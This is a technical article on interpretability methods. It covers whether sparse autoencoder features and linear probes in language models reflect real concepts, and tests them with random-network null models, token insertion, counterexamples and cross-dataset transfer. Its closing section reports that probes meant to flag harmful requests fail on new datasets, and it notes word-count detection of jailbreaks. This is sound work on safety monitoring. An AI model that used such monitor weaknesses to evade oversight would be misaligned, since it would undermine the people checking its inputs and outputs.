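No one knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers in the same study built artificial activations from known features. Each activation was the sum of about 20 of 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, counting a direction as found if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

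When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, every type explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. This matches the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, where common concepts had their own features but rare ones often didn't.

The artificial directions occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in text. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. But on Gemma's real activations, random versions of TopK came close to the trained one, as they did for the other types. Its success on artificial data therefore isn't a reason to trust its features in a language model. More generally, good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features, even when its size and sparsity are correct.

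### Could the features of a random network be real?

These results may look like false discoveries, but an SAE trained on a random network could also be describing it correctly. Suppose an input $\mathbf{x}$ is a sparse sum of directions, with the directions in the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{G}$, the few active amounts in a vector $\mathbf{z}$, and a little noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

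$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}=(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{G})\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{W}\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

The directions have changed, but the same few amounts in $\mathbf{z}$ are active. An SAE trained on the output can therefore find features that fire in the same places as before.

Tokens are an extreme case, because exactly one vocabulary entry is present at each position. Even a random network gives every occurrence of "tasks" the same input vector, and the residual stream carries that vector forward. A feature for "tasks" therefore accurately describes the network. The noise control's labels failed because it gives the word a new vector each time.

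Real layers do more than multiply matrices, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small random network with a ReLU. Before the network, SAEs needed far fewer active features to describe sparse inputs than to describe Gaussian noise. After it, the gap nearly disappeared because the noise had become almost as easy to describe sparsely. Random networks may therefore create apparent sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

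If the structure comes from the input, the SAE is working properly and the label "fires on 'tasks'" is true of both the random and the trained model. The label then describes the tokens and doesn't show what training added. If the random layers create the structure, the feature is a product of the architecture, and even an accurate label may describe nothing of interest. Either way, a high average score doesn't show that the SAE found learned computation. Neither explanation implies that trained models lack learned features, and Heap and colleagues explicitly say they don't claim this.

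### Choosing the null model

The right null model depends on the claim, because each one keeps some possible sources of a good score and removes others.

| Claim | Null model | What a clearly better score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned this feature | Random weights throughout, including the token vectors | Token identity and the architecture as the whole explanation |
| The layers compute this feature | Random layers with the trained token vectors | Information already in the token vectors |
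| Training the SAE found this feature | Trained model, frozen encoder | A lucky random firing pattern |
| The label describes a pattern in the text | Trained model, new noise for every token | A labeler that finds patterns in noise |

Keeping the trained token vectors while randomizing the layers can change the conclusion a lot. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from Pythia 160M's activations. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and about 38% remained after all the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better, so the layers do add geographical information. Someone comparing the probes only with guessing would have attributed all of the geographical information to the layers.

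The scale of the random weights also affects the comparison. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, models with noise matched to the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 models did, probably because training changes the size of the weights. Matched noise or shuffled weights are therefore a stricter test than step-0 weights.

Some null models can't test an SAE. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomly rotating the activations as an option that takes little compute. Rotation is a good test for a claim about individual neurons because it mixes them together. But it preserves lengths and angles, so an SAE trained on the rotated activations can reach the same minimum loss with the same firing pattern, and its labels would score just as well.

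### How many null models to run

One random network may score unusually high or low by chance. If $T$ is the trained model's score and $T_b$ is the score of null model number $b$ out of $B$, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calculates a p-value as

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of null models with } T_b\ge T}{B+1}$$

With one null model, the lowest possible p-value is 0.5, and getting below 0.05 takes at least 20 null models. In the paper's test, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing in every layer of BERT, but none significantly beat probes on 100 random versions of the model. Averaging random word vectors apparently preserves enough about which words a review contains to predict whether it is positive.

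Using twenty null models takes little compute for a probe but a lot for an SAE, because researchers have to train a separate SAE on each random network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports roughly 12 hours per SAE on one high-end GPU, so twenty would take about ten days. Researchers can save time by testing one layer or using a smaller SAE, as long as they do the same for the trained model.

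When a researcher has searched thousands of features for one that fits a concept, the fair comparison in the formula is with the best-fitting feature in each null model, found by the same search. Comparing the selected feature with an average random one would repeat the mistake that the paper's title refers to. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions because they had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests.

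### What to report beside the score

A paper should report the untrained model's score next to the trained model's, using the same labeler, scorer and test passages for both. It should also report single-token features separately, or at least plot entropy against score, because these features can raise both averages and hide a real difference. Testing how the features affect the model's output adds evidence of a kind that the SAE could not have taken from the text.

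It also helps to know how much the scores depend on the test passages. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) measured this for labels of individual weights. The researchers scored each weight on several samples of text and calculated

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\text{total variance of scores}-\text{variance from redrawing the text}}{\text{total variance of scores}}$$

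In models trained to have mostly zero weights, reliability was about 85% to 90%, so a weight's score depended mainly on the weight rather than on the sample. In an ordinary pretrained model, reliability was barely 50%. Many of that model's weights had passed only because the sample favoured them, and its apparent interpretability fell sharply once the researchers required a score confidently above the baseline. The same calculation works for SAE features and requires new passages and another round of scoring, but no further training.

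## Testing a claimed concept by inserting tokens and rewriting text

A feature can beat every null model and still respond to particular words rather than the concept in its label. A trained model learns the word "wait" along with whatever it learns about reconsidering a plan, so comparing it with a random model can't show which of the two a feature detects. A researcher can test this by inserting the words into text that lacks the concept, then by rewriting text that has the concept to use different words. Ma and colleagues ran both tests on features that seem to represent reasoning, in the same 2026 study that measured token concentration.

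Claims about reasoning features are hard to test because models that reason at length write in a recognisable style. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, note that DeepSeek-R1 uses words such as "maybe", "but" and "wait" when it reasons. They found 46 features in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and believe these features are responsible for the smaller model's reasoning, but the features might only detect the style.

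### Contrastive selection

Researchers often look for reasoning features by contrastive selection, choosing the features that fire much more on reasoning text than on other text. Ma and colleagues took each feature's highest activation in each passage and compared the two sets of passages using Cohen's $d$:

$$d=\frac{\bar a_R-\bar a_N}{s}\qquad\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{(n_R-1)\,s_R^2+(n_N-1)\,s_N^2}{n_R+n_N-2}}$$

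Here $\bar a_R$ and $\bar a_N$ are the average activations on reasoning and non-reasoning passages, $s_R$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations, and $n_R$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of passages. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Ma and colleagues took reasoning text from two collections. The first, s1K-1.1, has chains of thought for 1,000 difficult mathematics problems, and the second covers general questions, from science to everyday decisions. The non-reasoning text came from the version of the Pile without copyrighted material. They sampled 1,000 passages from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and kept the features with the highest $d$, up to 100 for each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection.

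A feature that detects a single word can easily pass this selection. Suppose a feature activates at 10 on "wait" and at zero on everything else, and that "wait" appears in 40% of reasoning passages and 2% of the others. Its average activations are then 4 and 0.2, the pooled standard deviation is about 3.6, and $d$ is 1.05, so this word detector would rank as a strong candidate for a reasoning feature.

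Cutting passages to 64 tokens probably makes this problem worse. A chain of thought tends to start with a restatement of the question and a plan, so the selection favours features for phrases such as "First, I need to". Features for later steps, such as checking a result, are less likely to be among the top 100.

The top-ranked features also depend on the choice of reasoning text. Across six combinations of Gemma 3 model and layer, the top 100 features for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32. This is well above chance, which would give an expected overlap of less than one among 16,384 features, but a feature for reasoning in general should appear in both lists.

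### Why sparsity may favour cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why an SAE might keep the style of reasoning text and lose the reasoning. In simplified notation, they treat an activation on reasoning text as a fixed cue plus variation from one piece of reasoning to another:

$$\mathbf h=c\,\mathbf v_1+\sum_{i=2}^{k}x_i\,\mathbf v_i$$

The directions $\mathbf v_1,\dots,\mathbf v_k$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The cue has size $c$ along the first direction. The variation is spread evenly over the other $k-1$ directions. Each $x_i$ is normally distributed with variance $b^2/(k-1)$, so the average squared size of the whole variation is $b^2$.

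The sparse code $\mathbf z$ minimises the usual SAE loss, with a penalty of $\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$. The solution moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. A cue larger than $\lambda/2$ therefore survives at size $c-\lambda/2$. For the variation, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k}z_i^2\Big]\le b^2\,\frac{2\,\varphi(u)}{u}\qquad\text{with}\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

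where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. In words, the more directions the variation covers, the less of it lies along any one of them, and the less of it survives the penalty.

For example, suppose the cue and the variation both have size 1 and $\lambda=0.4$, so the penalty removes anything below 0.2. The cue keeps $0.8^2$, or 64%, of its squared size. If the variation covers 100 directions, $u$ is 2 and at most 5.4% of the variation survives. If it covers only four, about 50% survives, by an exact calculation.

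The paper proves a similar result for TopK SAEs. With $K$ active features and $k$ directions, the share of the variation that remains is at most $K(2\ln(2(k-1))+2)/(k-1)$. This bound is 17% for ten active features and 1,000 directions.

These results depend on strong simplifications. The theorem assumes perpendicular directions, but a real SAE has more features than the activation has dimensions, so its directions can't all be perpendicular. The directions are also fixed in advance, so the theorem describes how an SAE uses its features, not how it learns them. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the cue has its own direction and the reasoning doesn't. A reasoning signal with its own direction would survive just as well as the cue. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could end up with cue features, but it isn't evidence about how a language model represents reasoning. Ma and colleagues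 call the analysis stylized and use it only to motivate their experiments.

### Inserting tokens into unrelated text

If a feature represents reasoning, a few words typical of reasoning shouldn't be enough to activate it. Ma and colleagues tested each selected feature as follows:

1. **Rank the tokens.** They calculated the feature's average activation on each token in the reasoning text, ignoring tokens that occurred fewer than five times.
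2. **Insert three.** They took 500 passages from the Pile and inserted three of the feature's top ten tokens into each.
3. **Measure the shift.** They compared the feature's highest activation with and without the inserted tokens, again using Cohen's $d$.
4. **Try other methods.** They used eight methods in all. These included putting the tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, replacing existing words, and inserting sequences of two or three tokens.
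5. **Classify the feature.** They used the largest $d$ from any method. A feature was "token-driven" at 0.8 or above, "partially token-driven" from 0.5 and "weakly token-driven" from 0.2. They called the rest "context-dependent".

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Text | Average highest activation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pile passages | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| The same passages with three inserted tokens | 2.2 | 2.4 |
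| Reasoning passages | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The difference between reasoning and Pile passages gives a $d$ of 2.4/2.55 = 0.94, so the feature is a good candidate. Inserting the tokens into Pile passages gives a $d$ of 1.2/2.21 = 0.54, so the feature counts as partially token-driven. The insertion closes half the gap between Pile and reasoning text, and something else must account for the other half. If another insertion method gave a $d$ of 0.85, the feature would count as token-driven.

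According to the abstract of Ma and colleagues, 45% to 90% of the selected features in each configuration responded to inserted tokens. The appendix has a few results outside that range. The figure was 43% for two configurations with Gemma 2 models, and 95% and 96% for two that ranked features by measures other than Cohen's $d$.

### How much the result depends on small effects

With 500 passages in each group, classifying each feature by the best of eight methods would rarely produce false alarms. The standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so a feature that did not respond to the inserted tokens would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 0.2 with at least one of the eight methods. The choice does make the test lenient, however, because a feature counts as responding even if seven of the methods have no effect on it.

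Counting small effects makes a bigger difference. The table below shows results for three of the models Ma and colleagues tested. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Model and reasoning text | Any response | Small effect only | Medium or large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 83% | 28% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general questions | 67% | 24% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 46% | 29% | 17% |
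| Gemma 2 9B, general questions | 43% | 33% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | 56% | 36% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, general questions | 43% | 35% | 8% |

In the Gemma 2 models, most of the features that responded did so only weakly. With a $d$ of 0.2 and normally distributed activations, a passage with inserted tokens would activate the feature more than an unaltered one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the tokens had no effect. Saying that words explain such a feature would be misleading. The evidence is much stronger for Gemma 3, where the largest effect per feature averaged between 0.54 and 1.47, depending on the configuration.

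Another of the paper's comparisons looks stronger than it is. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the average activation across features was 417 on the Pile, 550 with inserted tokens and 558 on mathematical reasoning. Ma and colleagues describe this as parity, since the tokens close 94% of the gap, but features with very large activations dominate the average. The median was 26 on the Pile, 69 with inserted tokens and 144 on reasoning text, so by the median the tokens close only 36% of the gap.

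A real concept detector might also activate on words closely associated with its concept. Inserting "Golden Gate" into a recipe would probably activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but that wouldn't show that the feature doesn't represent the bridge. Ma and colleagues avoid part of this objection by defining reasoning as a process, since words can accompany a process without carrying it out. Even so, "Wait, therefore" at the start of a passage is some evidence that reasoning will follow. A feature that represents this prediction would fail the test even though it represents more than a token.

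Checking where the feature fires would help separate these cases. A token detector should fire on the inserted tokens, whereas a feature for an expected style could also fire on the ordinary text that follows. This matters because putting the tokens at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of features in the one configuration that the paper analyses in detail. A second set of passages with three random tokens inserted would also be useful, since any insertion disrupts a passage.

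### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Features that didn't respond to inserted tokens might still follow a phrase, a sentence pattern or a tone. To test for these, Ma and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro try to break the link between each feature and reasoning. Gemini received the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating passages, with the activation at each token, and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of text:

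- **Non-reasoning text with the proposed pattern.** This counted as a false positive if it activated the feature to more than 50% of the feature's maximum on reasoning text.
- **Paraphrases of reasoning text without the pattern.** A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three valid examples of each. Ma and colleagues ran this test on up to 20 features per configuration. None of the 248 features they examined qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

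Counterexamples suggest that one feature in Gemma 3 4B responds to the phrase "First, I need to" rather than to addition. The feature fires on "I" in that phrase, and its strongest examples include a word problem about a girl who has seven marbles and finds two more. It fired just as strongly on a passage that began with the same phrase and continued with wiping crumbs off a table. When Gemini rewrote the marble problem without the phrase but kept the addition, the feature no longer fired.

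Other counterexamples are less clear. Ma and colleagues count deliberate planning as reasoning, yet one of their supposedly non-reasoning passages describes someone working out whether a car's tyres need air by finding the recommended pressure and looking for the tyre that seems low. Some paraphrases lose the reasoning they were meant to keep. In one original passage, the writer decides how to answer a question about AI research, but the paraphrase only reports that generative AI is advancing rapidly. Because the deliberation is gone, even a true reasoning feature may not fire on it. Ma and colleagues reviewed the counterexamples by hand, but annotators who didn't know the purpose of each text would be a better check.

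The stopping rule is also strict. Suppose a feature responded correctly to 90% of the texts of each kind, and the attempts were independent. With 50 attempts at each kind of error over ten rounds, Gemini would still have a 79% chance of finding three false positives and three false negatives. A single failed test is therefore weak evidence of how often a feature is wrong.

But of the 153 features for which the paper reports the number of rounds, 75% needed no more than two. By then Gemini had written at most ten texts of each kind, so at least three in ten had worked. These features often fail on text designed to make them fail. Three of the 153 reached the ten-round limit. Gemini's overall judgment was the last step for every feature, but the verdict on these three depends more on it.

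Running the same test on features for simpler concepts would show whether the test is too strict. For example, to test the well-studied feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Gemini could write about San Francisco without mentioning the bridge and describe the bridge without naming it. If that feature also failed, failure would not be specific to reasoning features. The feature might not pass, because its weaker examples include other landmarks.

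Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only particular models and types of SAE, that their search for counterexamples depends on Gemini and isn't exhaustive, and that their definition may exclude features that contribute to reasoning indirectly. Reasoning may also depend on many features acting together, or feature absorption may have split it into narrower ones. The study is therefore good evidence that contrastive selection is a poor way to find a reasoning feature, but not that models lack an internal representation of reasoning.

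### Steering the selected features

Ma and colleagues also measured how amplifying three features affected the model's answers. They chose the three with the highest $d$ on mathematical reasoning in Gemma 3 12B, and added each feature's direction to the residual stream at twice its maximum activation. They tested the model on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

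| Feature | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The final abstract says that steering "yields minimal changes", and an earlier version mentions slight degradations. Neither description fits a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA. The feature clearly affected the model's output, but that doesn't make it a reasoning feature. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score this far below that suggests that steering made many answers unusable, perhaps because it disrupted the model's writing in general. Steering equally hard in a random direction would show how much of the fall is specific to the feature.

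The AIME results are too imprecise to add much, since the largest fall, from 26.7% to 10.0%, is a difference of five problems. Ma and colleagues treat the experiment as supplementary and argue that accuracy under steering is an unreliable sign of what a feature represents.

### Evidence from studies that propose reasoning features

Galichin and colleagues wrote their paper before this critique appeared, but some of its results bear on the dispute. Ma and colleagues also tested Galichin and colleagues' SAE. Inserting tokens gave an average largest effect of 0.90 for features selected on mathematics and 0.52 for those selected on general questions. However, Ma and colleagues chose these features by Cohen's $d$, so the result doesn't test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues proposed.

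Galichin and colleagues selected their features from a list of words. They compared DeepSeek-R1's working with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that were more common in the working and seemed to signal reasoning. They then scored each feature $i$ by how much it fired near those words:

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j\mu_j^{\text{near}}}\,H_i^{0.7}-\frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j\mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

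Here $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's average activation from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average everywhere else. $H_i$ is the entropy of the feature's activation over the ten words, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The entropy term lowers the score of features that detect a single word such as "wait", but a feature for the general style of these words would still score well. The researchers read examples for the top 200 features and kept the 46 that seemed to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

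Their strongest evidence against a purely word-based explanation comes from training SAEs on different combinations of model and text. They counted a feature as present in a new SAE if one of that SAE's features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | General | 0% |
| Base model | Reasoning | 4% |
| Reasoning model | General | 0% |
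| Reasoning model | Reasoning | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

If the features only registered words, an SAE for the base model should have found many of them in the same reasoning text. It found about two of the 46, so most of the features seem to depend on something that changed when the model learned to reason. That change could still be stylistic, because the same training taught the model to write "wait" and "maybe" in new places. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that the training could also have rotated the directions for familiar words, which would make old features look absent. Inserting tokens and comparing where the features fire in the two models would help settle whether this happened.

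Their steering results differ sharply from those for Gemma. Using the same formula and strength, they report improvements from most of the features they tested fully. The unsteered model solved 53.3% of the AIME problems, and steering with the best feature raised this to 66.7%. On GPQA, six of the seven features in their results table improved accuracy by one to four percentage points, and the seventh reduced it by 3.5.

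These gains are less certain than they look. The largest gain on AIME is four problems out of 30, and every feature is compared with the same unsteered score, so if that score was low by chance, all the features would look better than they are. Galichin and colleagues also chose most of the features based on accuracy on another benchmark, MATH-500, so the improvements on that benchmark are unsurprising.

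Most of the features also made the model write more, which can raise accuracy by itself. Earlier work cited by Ma and colleagues improved a model's AIME score by adding "wait" where the model would have stopped reasoning, and a feature that merely promotes "wait" could have the same effect. Longer output doesn't explain the best AIME result, though, because the feature that produced it slightly shortened the model's reasoning.

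Other methods choose features for their effects rather than for the text that activates them. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts with features that promote keywords for a reasoning strategy, then ranks them by how well they control the strategy. Using them to redirect models from mistaken approaches raised accuracy by seven percentage points. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, copied features from a run in which a Pythia model reasoned step by step into one in which it didn't, which made the correct answer more likely. Both results are evidence that the features affect what the model does, but they don't show that the features fire only when reasoning takes place, as the label "reasoning feature" implies.

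In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested directions for specific behaviors, such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty, on 50 new tasks. Adding a direction to the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill models increased the corresponding behavior, and subtracting the direction reduced it. A direction that only made "wait" more likely might have the same effects, so the result does not rule out the token explanation.

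*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested that explanation for backtracking. It took a direction from the base model's activations shortly before backtracking in the text. This direction didn't promote backtracking words, but adding it made the reasoning model backtrack. Directions from later layers did promote such words but were less effective. So at least one effective direction does more than directly raise the probability of "wait", although later layers may still turn its effect into that word.

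A follow-up by Venhoff and colleagues, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), used directions from a base model to make it behave more like a reasoning model. When the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, steering only 5% to 12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the performance gap between the two models. The method recovered far less of the gap for models trained on another model's reasoning, the kind that Galichin and colleagues studied. It uses a separate direction for each category of reasoning and uses the reasoning model to determine when to apply each one. No single direction has to represent reasoning as a whole, so the method's success is compatible with the failure of every individual feature that Ma and colleagues tested.

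## Repeating a result on data built another way

The features that Ma and colleagues ranked highest on mathematical reasoning were mostly different from those they ranked highest on general questions, so a result from one dataset may not hold on another. Researchers usually check a result by choosing a feature or training a probe on part of a dataset and testing it on the rest, called the held-out split. A good score on the held-out split shows that the result isn't a fluke of particular examples, but the result may still depend on the process that produced the dataset, because both parts came from it.

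### Why a held-out split misses the confound

Suppose a feature responds only to a surface cue. It fires on a share $\alpha$ of the examples with the concept and a share $\beta$ of those without it, so its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{\alpha+(1-\beta)}{2}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}$$

A random split keeps $\alpha$ nearly the same in both parts, and likewise $\beta$. If they are 90% and 20% in the first part, the feature scores 85% there and about 85% on the second. Collecting more examples in the same way makes that figure more precise but doesn't reveal the cue. The score drops to 50% on a dataset where the cue is equally common in both classes, and below 50% if the cue is more common in the wrong class.

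The second dataset should come from a different source, because writing habits differ between authors and websites. It should also use a different format and wording, since the result could depend on either. Comparing corpora from different sources exposed the illusion in BERT. But the concept has to stay the same, or a failure to replicate could just mean the researcher tested for something else.

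### Answerability on five datasets

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether the model can answer a question. They selected features using SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them, and tested those features on four other datasets.

| Dataset | Answerable | Unanswerable | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
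| SQuAD | The passage contains the answer | The passage doesn't contain the answer | 1,800 |
| IDK | Where the deaths were, after "Singapore has reported 16 deaths" | Where an arrest was, when the passage names no place | 484 |
| BoolQ | A yes/no question about the passage | A question taken from a similar example | 2,000 |
| Equations | n / v, with both values given | n × t, with no value for t | 2,000 |
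| Celebrities | The age of the actor Gerard Butler | The age of an invented person | 600 |

They used Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 features at layers 20 and 31 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. For 2,000 SQuAD examples, they recorded every feature's value at the last token. For each feature, they fitted a slope and an intercept to predict the label from its value alone, and they used five-fold cross-validation to find the most predictive features. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the whole residual stream, repeating this with ten random training samples.

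At layer 31, the best features were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD, and the linear probes about 90%. Picking the best of 131,000 features doesn't explain the 80%, because if none of them carried any information, the best would reach only about 55% on 2,000 examples by luck.

Transfer was uneven. Several features and the linear probe did well on the equations. On IDK, a few of the top features matched the probe. A few also did fairly well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ. Results were generally worse at layer 20. Heindrich, in *understanding sae features using sparse feature circuits*, reports that some features beat the probes on particular pairs of datasets, others were close to random, and none reliably beat the probe on all the new data.

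Every dataset had some feature that could predict its labels with more than 80% accuracy, but the search on SQuAD often failed to find it. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single feature. When Heindrich and colleagues selected features on BoolQ instead, the features transferred considerably worse. They suggest that BoolQ's mismatched questions represent only one kind of unanswerability.

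They also reworded the SQuAD prompt in five ways, which barely affected either the features or the probe. Rewording the instructions is a much weaker test than changing the passages and questions, and a researcher who ran only the rewording test would have called the result robust.

The study can't fully separate reliance on a surface cue from a change of concept between datasets. In four of the datasets the answer depends on the text provided, but in the celebrity questions it depends on what the model knows about a person. A feature could correctly detect whether a passage contains the answer and still fail on the celebrity questions. That failure would show that the label "answerability" is too broad, but not that the feature responds to particular words.

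### Complete solutions mistaken for good reasoning

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) found such a confound in their own data. They used solutions written during reinforcement learning. A program had given each solution a reward between −1 and 3. They labeled 1,000 solutions with rewards of at least 2 as good reasoning and 1,000 with rewards of at most 0.5 as bad reasoning. They then trained a 16,384-feature SAE on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on these texts.

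Some of the features seemed to separate good reasoning from bad very clearly. These selected features had a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 means complete separation and 0 means none. The score compares each example's distance to its own class with its distance to the other class. One of these features responded to symbolic mathematics and another to words such as "formula", "remember" and "must".

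The selected features scored 0.79, but all 16,384 features together scored 0.005. Nagilla and colleagues kept only features that separated the two classes, compressed them with a program that tends to bring out clusters, and measured the separation on the same examples. A general-purpose SAE for the same model had no feature that met their selection threshold, and its 50 most class-dependent features scored only 0.02 after the same compression. So the 0.79 depended on training the SAE and selecting its features on this dataset.

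The two classes also differed in whether the solutions were complete:

| | Good reasoning | Bad reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a boxed final answer | 99% | 69% |
| Closes the reasoning block | 100% | 83% |
| Median length in words | 1,211 | 453 |

The boxed answer alone would give a balanced accuracy of 65% by the formula above. A classifier using only these three properties reached an AUROC of 0.70, and one using only counts of words and short phrases reached 0.84.

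Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation largely reflects completeness. Their results better support the broader claim that surface text could explain the separation. The 0.70 result has an uncertainty of ±0.20, so it might be no better than chance. Removing the answer and formatting cues lowered the word classifier's score only from 0.84 to 0.83, so other words also distinguish the classes. Some of these may reflect better reasoning, and others the type of problem.

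The paper doesn't report whether the SAE features still separate good solutions from bad ones when both are equally complete. The existing data would allow that test. Of the 1,000 bad solutions, 690 have a boxed answer and 830 close the reasoning block, so at least 520 do both. The test would compare these with good solutions that also do both, although matching the lengths as well would leave fewer pairs.

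### Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only words

A word classifier like this one gives a baseline for any probe or feature. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls it a floor and calculates how much of the remaining range a probe covers:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe accuracy}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows. Garg sets it to 1 for most language-model probes. A stronger word classifier could raise the floor, so $U$ is approximate.

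If word counts alone predict a label accurately, the test can't distinguish a probe for the concept from a probe for the words. For example, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. The probes' accuracy was 94% to 98%, but word counts alone gave 92% to 98%. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with those attributes, so the attributes were visible in the text. The chat model may still represent these attributes, but the probes' accuracy isn't evidence that it does.

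The baseline set by word counts varies a lot between concepts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaking (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For sentiment they gave 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method using activations, because the meaning of phrases such as "not bad" depends on how the words combine.

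### A truth probe that transferred

Garg also applied the floor to probes that Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained to separate true statements from false ones in Llama 2. Two of their datasets compare numbers, one using "larger than" and the other "smaller than". The word classifier was at least 97% accurate on each, so a probe's high score within either dataset is weak evidence that the probe detects truth.

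Transfer gave much better evidence:

| Trained on | Tested on | Words only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both number datasets | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Facts about cities and their negations | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Facts about cities | Their negations | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

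In the first row, knowing about number words doesn't help to judge whether a translation is correct, and the word classifier fell to chance, as expected. The probes scored 97%, which gives a $U$ of 0.94. This is strong evidence that they had learned something more general than wording.

In the last row, the cue is reversed. If a high first number usually makes "larger than" true, it usually makes "smaller than" false. The word classifier got every answer wrong, and the 13B probe got 93% wrong. Training on both number datasets probably helped because the cue pointed in opposite directions in the two datasets, so the probe couldn't use it.

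Negation can have the same effect. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts scored almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of facts. Held-out accuracy alone would not have shown that the middle layers were better.

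### A harmfulness probe that didn't transfer

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out examples, and the researchers then tested them on other datasets. The table shows the share of requests that each of four probes flagged as harmful, calculated from the reported accuracies. The harmless training examples all came from Alpaca, a set of instructions.

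| Model and harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The first probe still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests a little, and a lower threshold would catch more of the harmful ones. The last probe flagged a tenth of the harmless requests and almost none of the harmful ones, so its threshold can't be the main problem.

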